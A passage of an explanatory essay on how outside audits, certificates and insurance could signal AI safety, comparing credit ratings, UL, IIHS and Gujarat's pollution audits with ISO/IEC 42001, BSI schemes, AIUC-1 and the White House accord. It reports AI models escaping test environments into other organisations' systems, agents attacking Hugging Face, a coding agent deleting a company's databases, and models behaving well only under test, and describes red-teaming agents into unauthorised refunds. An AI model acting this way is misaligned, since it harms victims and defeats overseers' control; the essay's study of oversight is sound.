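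A downgrade does not always mean that investors lose money, and an honest agency with a bad model could have given too many top grades. But research on one agency, cited by Duflo and colleagues, suggests that its staff knew some grades were too high. The team that monitored complex securities after they were sold judged them more accurately than the team that had rated them for paying clients, and the size of the disagreement between the two teams predicted later downgrades.

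Lenient ratings were profitable for years before the damage became visible. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the three largest credit rating agencies' annual revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly because they were rating complex securities. The subcommittee concluded that the mass downgrades that began in July 2007 were perhaps the most important immediate trigger of the financial crisis, as Insurance Journal (2011) reported.

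Concern for their reputation did not stop the credit rating agencies in time. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes the common criticism that the issuer-pays model distorts ratings when agencies do not fear official penalties or losing their reputation enough. An AI certifier could be similarly tempted to be too lenient if its mistakes came to light only in a rare disaster, because it might collect fees for many years before anyone had reason to doubt its certificates.

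### When insurers paid for the testing

Two American testing organisations have a better reputation, and insurers either funded them early on or still fund them. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) uses them to argue that AI developers should have to buy liability insurance. The essay describes their history but doesn't measure how much they improved safety, so it is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment.

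Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on billions of products, began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau. Electricity was new and dangerous, and fire insurers, who had to pay when buildings burned, backed the laboratory to learn which equipment was safe. They would lose money if it approved unsafe equipment.

Manufacturers now pay UL to test their products, much as issuers pay for credit ratings. Weil thinks this arrangement still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want a reliable mark. That cannot be the whole explanation, because TRUSTe was lenient even though the websites with its seals also harmed their own users.

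Another difference may be how easily people can trace a failure. If a heater catches fire, investigators can often work out what went wrong and whose mark was on it. Someone who starts getting hundreds of unwanted emails may have no idea which website passed on their address. Mistakes can therefore damage UL's reputation more easily than they damaged TRUSTe's, even though both took money from the companies they certified.

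Car insurers still fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which tests cars, so carmakers cannot threaten to withhold a fee if they dislike a rating. The insurers want accurate ratings because they pay for the damage that cars cause.

IIHS also rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians are not the carmaker's customers, and a driver choosing a car may not think much about them. But nearly every US state requires car owners to have insurance that covers harm to others, so insurers lose money when a car hits someone. This requirement gives insurers much of their reason to pay for these tests.

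Insurers have influenced safety in other industries too. Weil notes that they developed inspection systems for boilers and made aviation cover depend on pilots' qualifications and the condition of the aircraft. But he warns that having money at risk does not guarantee that insurers will check risks well. Insurers also need enough capital to pay claims, and their customers need to bear part of each loss so they stay careful.

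### Why cyber insurance is harder

An insurer that wants to prevent losses also has to know what prevents them. UL could overheat a wire in a laboratory to see whether it caught fire, and the result would be much the same a year later. Insurers who cover companies against hacking have a harder task, because hackers look for ways around the safeguards companies adopt. Weil points out that insurers began selling cyber cover while data on losses were still accumulating. They therefore had to choose which safeguards to ask for before they had good evidence of which worked.

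Even a large insurer can take years to learn whether a safeguard works. Suppose it covers 1,000 similar companies, and half of them use a safeguard that cuts the annual risk of a serious breach from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. In an average year it would receive ten claims from the companies without the safeguard and five from those with it. But if the safeguard were useless and both groups faced a 2 per cent risk, their claims would still differ by five or more in about three years out of ten. The insurer would need several years of claims to be reasonably sure, and by then hackers might have changed their methods.

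The comparison can also mislead an insurer. Companies that adopt one safeguard may be more careful in other ways, so the insurer may credit the safeguard with the effects of their general caution. If the insurer then gives a discount to everyone who has the safeguard, less careful companies may install it and change nothing else.

Trout lists other failures that critics have found in insurers' record of reducing harm. Some insurers charged too little to win market share, or did not coordinate with one another. Some encouraged customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. An insurer that behaves like this still loses money when it misjudges a risk, but its customers do not become any safer.

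AI risk resembles cyber risk more than the risk from electrical wiring, because developers change their models often and some users look for ways around the safeguards. AI insurers can run their own tests on a model instead of waiting for claims, but they still have to find out whether good test results predict fewer losses in real use.

### Which conditions hold for AI

The table compares the older cases on the points that seem to have mattered most.

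| | Who chose and paid the checker | When mistakes came to light | What the checker lost by being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | The website | Seldom, because users could not easily trace the harm | Very little |
| Gujarat, usual system | The factory | Seldom, because hardly anyone rechecked | Very little in practice |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers chose at random; a central fund paid | Usually within weeks, through rechecks | Part of its fee, in the second year |
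| Credit ratings before 2008 | The issuer | After years, and many at once | Its reputation, but only after years of high revenue |
| UL in its early years | Fire insurers backed it | When buildings burned | Its backers had to pay claims |
| IIHS | Car insurers | After crashes | Its backers have to pay claims |

AI developers usually choose and pay their own auditors, and Weil notes that they typically would under most current proposals for private oversight too. Under Gujarat's later system, factories pay for the audit but do not choose the auditor. Separating payment from choice in this way reduces the conflict of interest, noted earlier, in letting developers buy their own certificates. Developers could still decide whether to seek a certificate, so buyers could learn something from its absence, but someone else would pick the auditor.

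Random assignment is harder to arrange in a voluntary market. Gujarat's factories could not legally refuse an audit, but an AI developer that disliked its assigned auditor could switch to a certifier that let it choose its own. Large customers could prevent this by accepting only certificates from bodies that assign auditors. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to understand a client, as in financial auditing. Longer assignments would probably suit AI companies too, because an outsider can take months to learn their models and internal procedures.

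Many everyday AI failures are visible. If a shop's chatbot invents a discount, both the shop and the customer soon know. But a certifier can be wrong about rare failures for a long time without anyone noticing, as the rating agencies were. Rechecks can find such mistakes before an accident. A second team could repeat a random sample of an auditor's tests within days, if the developer kept a copy of the model the auditor tested.

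Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters during the audit and switch them off afterwards. Unannounced rechecks could catch this, but they would not expose an AI model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

A certifier can have a reason to take care even if it does not have to pay for accidents. In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, the least accurate auditors earned a third less than the most accurate ones, and no auditor had to pay for the harm that pollution caused. An AI auditor's fee could likewise depend on whether a second team confirmed its results. The auditor would then have a reason to be accurate even about failures so rare that no accident happened during its contract. This would work only for what the second team could measure, and nobody can measure a model's chance of causing a disaster as directly as a laboratory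 can measure pollution in a water sample.

Someone also has to act on the results. Gujarat's dirtiest factories reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity. When a certificate is voluntary, customers have to act by refusing to buy, and they have less reason to do so if the AI system is more likely to harm other people than them.

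## Certificates and audits that AI companies now display

In late 2026, many large AI vendors can show customers a certificate or report from an outside assessor. These documents cover very different things. Some assessors look at how a company organises its work, others test a finished product, and a few examine the most capable models and the companies that build them.

### A certificate for how a company manages AI

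Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. CEPA, a policy research centre, calls it AI's first global trust mark. The standard requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess the risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge.

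A company that wants an ISO certificate hires a private certification body to audit it, since ISO does not inspect companies or award certificates itself. A second standard, published in 2025, sets requirements for these certification bodies.

The certificate shows that an outside auditor found the company has a process for managing AI risks. This is useful because customers cannot learn how a company makes decisions just by using its products. But the certificate assesses management rather than model behavior, so a developer could hold every required meeting, record every decision and still release a model that gives dangerous advice. As CEPA notes, certification does not guarantee that ChatGPT is accurate, that Claude cannot be misused or that Gemini is free from bias. AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained it for only parts of their AI operations, so customers need to check that it covers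 the product they are considering.

When six large rivals all hold the same certificate, it cannot help a customer choose among them. This pooling outcome may have arisen because all six manage AI risks well or because the standard is easy enough for a careless company to meet, and a customer cannot tell which from the list of holders.

The certificate may still distinguish these companies from vendors that lack it, but the difference partly reflects size. Suppose certification costs $100,000 in fees, consultants and staff time. That is $10 per customer for a vendor with 10,000 business customers and $2,000 per customer for a vendor with 50. If each customer pays $500 more for a certified product, the large vendor will get certified as long as it can pass, and the small one won't, however careful it is. CEPA warns that small vendors may struggle with the cost. A customer who treats a missing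 certificate as a sign of carelessness may therefore reject a careful vendor that has too few customers to justify the cost.

Certified companies can still have serious incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI has also disclosed incidents in which its models reached beyond their test environments. The standard requires a company to watch for problems and respond to them, not to have none, so these incidents do not show that the auditors were wrong to certify either company. But a customer who took the certificate as a guarantee against such incidents would have misread it.

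### Tests of particular products

On 14 October 2026, the British standards body BSI, which also certifies companies for ISO/IEC 42001, announced three schemes for individual AI products. Biometric Update describes what each covers.

Under one scheme, BSI tests finished applications that use large language models, such as chatbots and summarising tools. It can measure whether answers are correct, relevant and consistent with the facts, and whether the application produces toxic text. BSI tests the whole application, including the company's own data, instructions and safeguards, because these can make the same underlying model behave quite differently.

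Another scheme, run by BSI, examines how a developer identifies and controls the risks of one product. It uses two existing frameworks for managing AI risk, one American and one international. Developers that pass receive a certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust. The scheme is more specific to the product than ISO/IEC 42001, but it still mainly checks how the developer handles risk.

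The remaining scheme covers biometric systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions. The Act requires an outside assessment of some high-risk systems before developers can sell them in the EU. Only a designated "notified body" can carry out that assessment, and BSI is still seeking designation, so its scheme is a pilot that helps developers prepare. DEKRA, a rival with Dutch accreditation for the same kind of work, has not announced a designation either. The EU has moved the deadline for these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, which gives developers time to prepare.

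In each of these schemes, the company that wants the assessment is the assessor's paying customer.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | What a user may infer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI risks | The company has a process for this, at least in the operations that the certificate covers |
| BSI language model assessment | The answers a finished application gives | How well the tested version did on those tests |
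| BSI risk management assessment | How the developer finds and controls one product's risks | The developer has looked for risks and has controls for those it found |
| BSI biometric assessment (pilot) | Technical documents, quality management and, where relevant, the model and its data | The developer has prepared for the legal assessment, not that it has passed |

The language model assessment produces a report on strengths and weaknesses, and a company may show only its good reports. Suppose a mediocre chatbot has a 30 per cent chance of scoring above 90 on a test, and its developer commissions a new test after each of four minor updates. The chatbot then has a 76 per cent chance of scoring above 90 at least once. Customers should therefore ask how many assessments the company commissioned and whether the version on sale is the one that scored well.

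### Britain's plan to improve the assessors

The British government wants to encourage the AI assurance industry. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), counts more than 524 companies in the UK market and estimates that they contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third-party firms make up a relatively small part of this market.

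*Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance* (Bourne and Leader) summarises four weaknesses in AI assurance that the roadmap identifies. It is unclear what standards assurance should meet, and when the roadmap appeared, the UK's national accreditation service had not accredited any of the existing AI assurance certifications. Assurance firms struggle to find staff who understand both the technology and the law. Their clients may withhold training data or model details because of confidentiality or security concerns, or because they do not know what an auditor needs. Firms also have few places to work together on new methods, although the technology changes quickly.

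The first weakness allows a lemons problem among assessors, as can happen among seals. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) compares three remedies the government considered: certifying the people who do the work, certifying particular methods such as bias audits, and accrediting whole firms. Training courses for individuals would have to keep up with a changing field. Certifying methods could be too expensive for small firms, and approved methods might soon be outdated. Accreditation depends on technical standards, which are still few and narrow.

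The government decided to start with qualifications for individual assessors and to leave the other two options for later. Qualifications may help where assessors lack skill, but they do less to prevent conflicts of interest. Gujarat's regulator recertified its pollution auditors every two years, but they still filed false reports when the factories they audited chose and paid them. Accrediting assessment firms would at least involve checking their impartiality.

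Progress has been gradual. In January 2026, BSI became the first body accredited under the accreditation service's scheme to certify companies for ISO/IEC 42001. In June the government launched a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, set out the skills assessors need and list the information they should be able to see, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*. techUK, a trade association and member of the consortium, acknowledges in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that at that point there was still no agreed description of those skills and no professional body to uphold standards.

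### What an audit of a leading developer would examine

Brundage and colleagues propose a more demanding check for developers of frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Their four AI Assurance Levels differ in how much the auditor can see and how much it has to take on trust. They also give very rough cost estimates.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
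|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Differences between what the documents describe and what staff do; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Part of the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, records of past incidents, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas it did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
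| 3 | Several years | Every model, and any decision or process it wants to examine | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, computer hardware and, at short notice, company premises | Methods of cheating that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

An audit's level determines what a user can conclude from a good result. After a level 1 audit, the auditor might report that it found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. After a level 2 audit, it might report that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. Neither result would rule out deliberate deception, as a level 4 audit is meant to do.

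Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, in the near term, level 2 for the most advanced. In January 2026, they thought that level 2 audits could be ready by the middle of the year but levels 3 and 4 needed more research.

They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate report on one product can give a false picture of the developer. A company might have a well-protected public chatbot but also use a more powerful model internally with fewer restrictions. It might change a safety filter the week after the audit. Its public product might be secure while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are stored on a poorly protected server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditor approved. The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI began in test environments, so an audit of only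 the products on sale could have missed the danger.

Audit results can also go out of date within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that a certificate should state the model version and safety settings it covers, and lapse or drop to a lower level when these change significantly.

In January 2026, most outside assessments fell well short of this, and most assessors had only an ordinary user's access. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts for a few weeks at most, and developers sometimes did not name them. Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, among the first level 1 audits. METR examined Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. It saw an unredacted version of one relevant document, so it could tell the public whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. Brundage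 and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on this sort of evaluation.

### Whether audits would stop careless firms from making the same claims

Brundage and colleagues see such audits as a remedy for the problem noted at the start, that less cautious developers can, at lower cost, make much the same safety claims as responsible ones.

Publishing more information does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer that documents its system's weaknesses gives useful material to regulators, competitors and people who want to sue it, which a developer can avoid by revealing little. An auditor could ease the problem by reading the confidential details and publishing only its conclusion.

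Both groups have professional ties to the outside checks they favour. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR, and two work for an AI insurance company. Papakonstantinou and colleagues wrote for the Digital Trust Council, which argues for independent certification. But their reasoning is close to Akerlof's and does not depend on who puts it forward.

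An audit's value as a signal of safety depends on careless developers failing it, because the fee alone will not keep them away. Suppose that passing would bring a large developer an extra $50 million from cautious business customers. If the audit costs $500,000, a careless developer with a 30 per cent chance of passing can expect to gain $14.5 million by applying. The fee would deter it only if its chance of passing were below 1 per cent, and even a $5 million fee would deter it only if that chance were below 10 per cent.

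As with certificates, publishing failed audits would do more to separate safe developers from careless ones than raising the fee would. If a failed audit cost a developer $25 million in business, a careless developer would lose $3 million on average by applying, while a safe one with a 90 per cent chance of passing would still gain $42 million on average.

The auditor must also be willing to fail a client. Brundage and colleagues argue that payment should not depend on the result, but recognise that this is not enough, since an auditor may still fear losing the next contract or access to the next model. Rules in other fields treat an auditor's independence as doubtful when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's fees. That limit would be hard to meet in an industry with so few leading developers. An auditor whose fees came equally from six clients would receive about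 17 per cent from each.

The proposal would require someone other than the developer to pay for level 3 audits. Insurers could pay, or business users, or a regulator-run fund financed by a levy on the industry. The proposal leaves the choice open because there is little evidence on which works best, although the Gujarat experiment suggests that a central fund can work when someone also rechecks the results.

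### The White House accord

The largest American developers have since promised to bring in outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. As Mascellino explains, it commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of checks:

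1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

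The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start".

The third layer leaves a lot undecided. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Schellman, which Desai heads as chief executive, sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business if developers had to use accredited assessors, but the omissions are plain enough. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the accord specifies neither a common auditor nor a single testing method.

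Two developers could therefore keep the same promise in different ways. One might give a specialist team access to its models and staff for six months. The other might hire a consultancy for a week to review safety controls it had helped to design. Desai warns about the second arrangement, which has a well-known precedent in accounting. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, as Brundage and colleagues recount. Such an auditor may have to criticise its own advice and risk losing the larger of its two contracts.

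The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, so the audited companies may end up writing the rules for their auditors. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). California enacted two laws on the subject the same month, including one that sets standards for independent verification organizations.

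The accord also does not commit companies to telling customers what the auditors find. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four layers, which send the reports to a committee of the company's own board and do not call for publication. If all six companies hire an auditor and none publishes the results, customers will know that each company was audited but not whether the results were good. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the board sees the full report and the company publishes a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

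Private reports can still improve safety if the company acts on them, but it may not. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives would find it harder to ignore a board committee that hears directly from an outside auditor, provided that the committee's members are independent of the executives.

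### Whether certificates have changed sales, prices or safety

A certificate clearly affects sales when the law requires it. Once the EU's rules for high-risk systems take effect, some developers will need an outside assessment to sell them in the EU. The effect of voluntary certificates is much less certain.

Supporters of certificates and audits mostly cite figures about opinions, such as the FocalData research, mentioned earlier, on whether outside validation would make business leaders trust AI tools more. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital. In it, 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. Investors may therefore want to reward safer companies without knowing which they are. CEPA thinks ISO/IEC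 42001 offers nervous corporate customers something valuable, but gives no figures for what those customers paid for it.

None of this shows that a certificate raised a developer's sales, let it charge more or reduced the number of incidents. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also mention surveys in which companies that invest in responsible AI adopt the technology faster. But these companies may be better run, and so might have adopted AI just as quickly without the investment.

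Researchers could learn more by tracking prices and sales as vendors gain certificates at different times. Jiang and colleagues made a similar comparison between Moody's and S&P when only one of them charged bond issuers. This would be easier with small vendors, because most large ones already hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

Incident rates would be harder to compare because companies find and report many of the incidents themselves. A careful company that notices and reports eight of its 10 incidents in a year would appear to have a worse record than a careless company that notices and reports only five of its 20. Certification could widen this gap in reporting, since ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to monitor their systems for problems. A fair comparison would need an outside party to test certified and uncertified systems in the same way, as SiteAdvisor did with websites.

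## Guarantees and insurance-backed certificates for AI

If a certified AI product causes damage, the certificate does not compensate anyone. Some vendors therefore also promise to pay for certain kinds of damage, and insurers back some of these promises.

### Promises that vendors make themselves

The best-known promises concern copyright. Microsoft's Copilot commitment originally protected only customers who had used the product's built-in guardrails and content filters. This condition limits moral hazard, because customers who switch off the filters bear the risk themselves. It also gives the vendor grounds to refuse a claim, so customers would be wise to keep a record of their settings.

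Google and Anthropic have made copyright promises too. Such promises no longer help customers choose between the large vendors, but they can still set those vendors apart from smaller ones that cannot afford to match them. Trout and colleagues report that some smaller vendors have bought insurance to make a similar promise.

However, customers can learn little about other risks from a vendor's promise to cover copyright claims. A vendor may be confident that it can afford any copyright suit and still not know how often its AI agent will delete a customer's files.

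Vendors of specialised agents tend to promise more about how their products will behave than makers of general chatbots do. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Rune Kvist says that the maker of a general chatbot promises only a helpful tool, while the maker of a customer-support agent may promise to resolve a certain share of enquiries. Kvist and his fellow interviewee, Rajiv Dattani, founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them. Dattani says that companies building such agents often have too few assets to make large promises on their own.

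### Insurance designed for AI

The German reinsurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI models since 2018. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* lists Munich Re's product, aiSure, alongside cover from AXA XL and Armilla AI. These policies pay for specific problems, such as a model that performs worse than expected, gives false answers or infringes intellectual property.

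Performance cover is simplest when both sides can measure failure. Suppose a vendor promises that its model will misread no more than 2 per cent of a customer's invoices, and agrees to pay $10,000 for each percentage point above that. An insurer can test the model, set a price and take over the payments. If the model misreads 5 per cent, the insurer pays $30,000, and nobody has to prove how much damage the errors did. Dattani describes a similar approach called parametric insurance, in which an agreed event triggers an agreed payment. This approach suits frequent, countable errors better than a single leak of confidential data, which may cost one customer nothing and another millions.

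Armilla sells broader liability cover. Beinsure describes it as a managing general agent, a company that designs and sells policies on behalf of the insurers that pay the claims. Armilla's insurers are in the Lloyd's of London market. Armilla AI (2026) announced in January that it had raised its maximum cover to $25 million per organisation.

Armilla has also linked its insurance to certification. In *From ISO/IEC 42001 Certification to Insurable AI* (2025), it says that companies assessed by its partner A-LIGN could qualify for "preferential terms", but it does not give the size of the discount. If a company paid $200,000 a year for insurance and saved 10 per cent, the $20,000 annual saving would cover a fifth of the $100,000 that certification cost in the earlier example. Armilla also tests how well the AI performs, which the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not cover.

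Some vendors want insurance mainly as a signal. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and has invested in AIUC, recalls asking the maker of an AI automation product whether he would like to buy insurance. The maker said his agents had caused no serious trouble so far, but he would like insurance if only to show it to prospective business customers.

### Policies that now exclude AI

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so it was unclear whether they covered damage caused by AI. Kvist says insurers had not included AI risk in their prices because they did not know how to price it. Careless and careful vendors alike might therefore have had some cover for their AI at no extra cost.

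Insurers have begun to close this gap in different ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that the Insurance Services Office released standard exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The office, which is unrelated to the standards body ISO, drafts policy language for much of the US market. Its main exclusion removes injuries, property damage and advertising claims caused by AI from general liability policies. Some large insurers have also asked regulators to let them exclude all AI-related claims from policies that cover company directors or professional mistakes.

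Many cyber insurers have instead added wording that explicitly covers AI, but often only for small amounts. A company with $5 million of cyber insurance might have only $500,000 for an AI claim. Some policies also exclude a single AI failure that affects many customers at once.

Cyber policies also tend to be written for break-ins. In April 2026, an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production databases and backups of a company called PocketOS. Because the agent used a valid access token, a typical cyber policy might not pay. Reuters reports that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording to address losses caused by agents using access they were given.

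The victims of a rogue agent may be better covered than the company that ran it. *When AI Goes Rogue*, published by the law firm Stewarts on 3 December 2026, considers the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face that July. A typical cyber policy would probably cover a victim like Hugging Face, because it covers unauthorised access by a person or a program. Exclusions for such attacks are not yet common. The operator's policy might not cover its liability to the victim, particularly if nobody could show that the operator had done something wrong.

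Companies may not have noticed these changes. In an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Her company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, so it benefits if they take AI more seriously. But under the new exclusions, a vendor can truthfully tell customers it is insured even if its policy would pay nothing for an AI failure.

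The exclusions could make AI-specific cover a better signal of safety. Once ordinary policies exclude AI, a vendor that wants cover for it has to satisfy an insurer that assesses its AI specifically. A careless vendor may then have to pay more than a careful one, or go without.

### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC combines a certificate with insurance. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*. Its standard, AIUC-1, contains more than 50 controls (specific safeguards and procedures) covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. One control requires measures to stop an agent leaking personal data, and another requires an independent test for made-up answers at least every three months.

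The promotional newsletter Why You Should Join explains the process using an imaginary customer-support agent that can issue refunds. The table follows that example and adds details about the auditors from Schellman (2026), the first firm AIUC authorised to do the audits, and from Sensiba (2026), which joined later.

| Step | Who does it | What happens to the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Define what to certify | The vendor and AIUC | They list the data it can read, the tools it can use and the decisions it must pass to a human |
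| Attack it | AIUC | Testers try to talk it into refunds that break the shop's policy |
| Fix and retest | The vendor and AIUC | The vendor adds checks on large refunds, and AIUC repeats the attacks that worked |
| Audit | An accredited firm that the vendor chooses | The auditor inspects code, settings, logs and plans for handling incidents |
| Certify | AIUC | The vendor receives a certificate for one year and a report to show customers |
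| Insure, if the vendor wants cover | A partner insurer | The policy can pay for unauthorised refunds, up to its limit and after the vendor has paid its own share |
| Test again | AIUC | New attacks follow at least every three months |

The vendor pays for certification. When Labenz suggested a price in the five or six figures, depending on the product, Kvist said that was broadly right. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* estimates that a company with good AI management procedures already in place could finish certification in five to ten weeks.

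The testing can make products safer. Kvist says that some types of attack succeed up to 25 per cent of the time in the first round, and that failure rates often fall by 90 per cent after the vendor adds safeguards. Even if the rate fell from 25 to 2.5 per cent, an attacker who could try 100 times would almost certainly succeed. Real attackers also change their methods. Labenz cites a paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which human testers eventually got past essentially every defence they faced. Quarterly retests help, as long as AIUC keeps adding new attacks.

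Some of the standard's requirements are easier to meet than others. Kvist says that much of the standard concerns disclosure, so that a hospital and a shop can each decide what level of risk to accept. According to CompliancePoint's summary, vendors must "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. Vendors may therefore need only a written description of these guardrails, even though a failure here could do the most harm to outsiders.

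### What ElevenLabs' insurance covers

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to announce insurance based on AIUC-1. According to ElevenLabs, businesses have deployed more than three million voice agents on its platform for work such as customer support, sales and scheduling. Its agents went through 5,835 technical tests across 14 categories of risk.

Customers need to know how many tests the agents failed, as well as how many were run. If the agents passed every test, and the tests had been a random sample of real conversations, the true failure rate would probably be below about one in 1,900. At that rate, three million conversations could still produce more than 1,500 failures. The tests were deliberate attacks, so ordinary conversations might fail less often, but a determined attacker might succeed more often than the testers did.

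The insurance covers losses caused by the agents' actions. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), a press release from 11 February, gives the example of an agent that tells a customer something false. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), an unofficial summary of an interview with Kvist, adds leaked data and unauthorised advice.

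Neither company's announcement names the insurers or says how much they would pay. Why You Should Join says that AIUC markets cover of up to $50 million in general, but ElevenLabs' limit may be different. The announcements also leave unclear whether each business that uses the agents would have its own cover or all of them would share one limit. If a single fault harmed 2,000 businesses that shared a $50 million limit, they would receive an average of at most $25,000 each.

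ElevenLabs says that agents built on its platform are "up to 75% of the way" to certification, but they are not certified automatically. Much of the remaining risk depends on what a business lets its agent do. An agent that only answers questions about opening hours is less dangerous than one that can change customers' bookings, even if both use the same platform.

Other certified products have had fewer tests. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, announced in August that its tool for studying how organisations work had been certified after more than 900 tests (KPMG, 2026). A narrow product may need fewer tests than a voice platform, so the lower number does not make the tool less safe. But both vendors can display the same certificate, so a customer who wants to know how thoroughly AIUC tested a product has to read the report.

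### The accountants' professional body joins in

In October 2026, AIUC began offering a joint assurance service with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the main professional body for US accountants. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

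*AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes a service that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an AICPA framework under which accountants report on how a company protects its systems and data. Many large customers already ask software vendors for a SOC 2 report, so adding AIUC-1 could bring AI testing to buyers who would not have thought to ask for it.

The partnership gives AIUC-1 the backing of an established profession, but it does not remove the conflicts of interest. AIUC was still accrediting the auditors and running the technical tests when Sensiba announced its accreditation in November 2026, after the partnership began. SOC 2 has also had trouble with lenient auditors. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* says that audit firms competing for repeat business have damaged SOC 2's credibility by promising to make the process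 fast and easy.

### Too many roles for one company?

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step.

AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products to submit for certification. A company could certify an agent that answers simple questions and leave out one that can move customers' money. The vendor also chooses the auditor. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, model versions, tools and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

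AIUC also sometimes helps vendors pass. Dattani says one early customer had only two or three employees, so AIUC worked closely with it to put the required safeguards in place and fix the problems that testing had found. This probably made the product safer, but it also meant AIUC was judging work it had helped to do, much as Arthur Andersen did at Enron. Schellman says it only assesses vendors and does not advise them, which reduces the problem for the audit but not for AIUC's own tests.

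Some of AIUC's customers are also its business partners. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced in May that its agents had earned the certificate and that its platform supports AIUC-1 audits. AIUC therefore had a commercial reason to want Fieldguide to pass, although the announcement contains no evidence that the tests were lenient.

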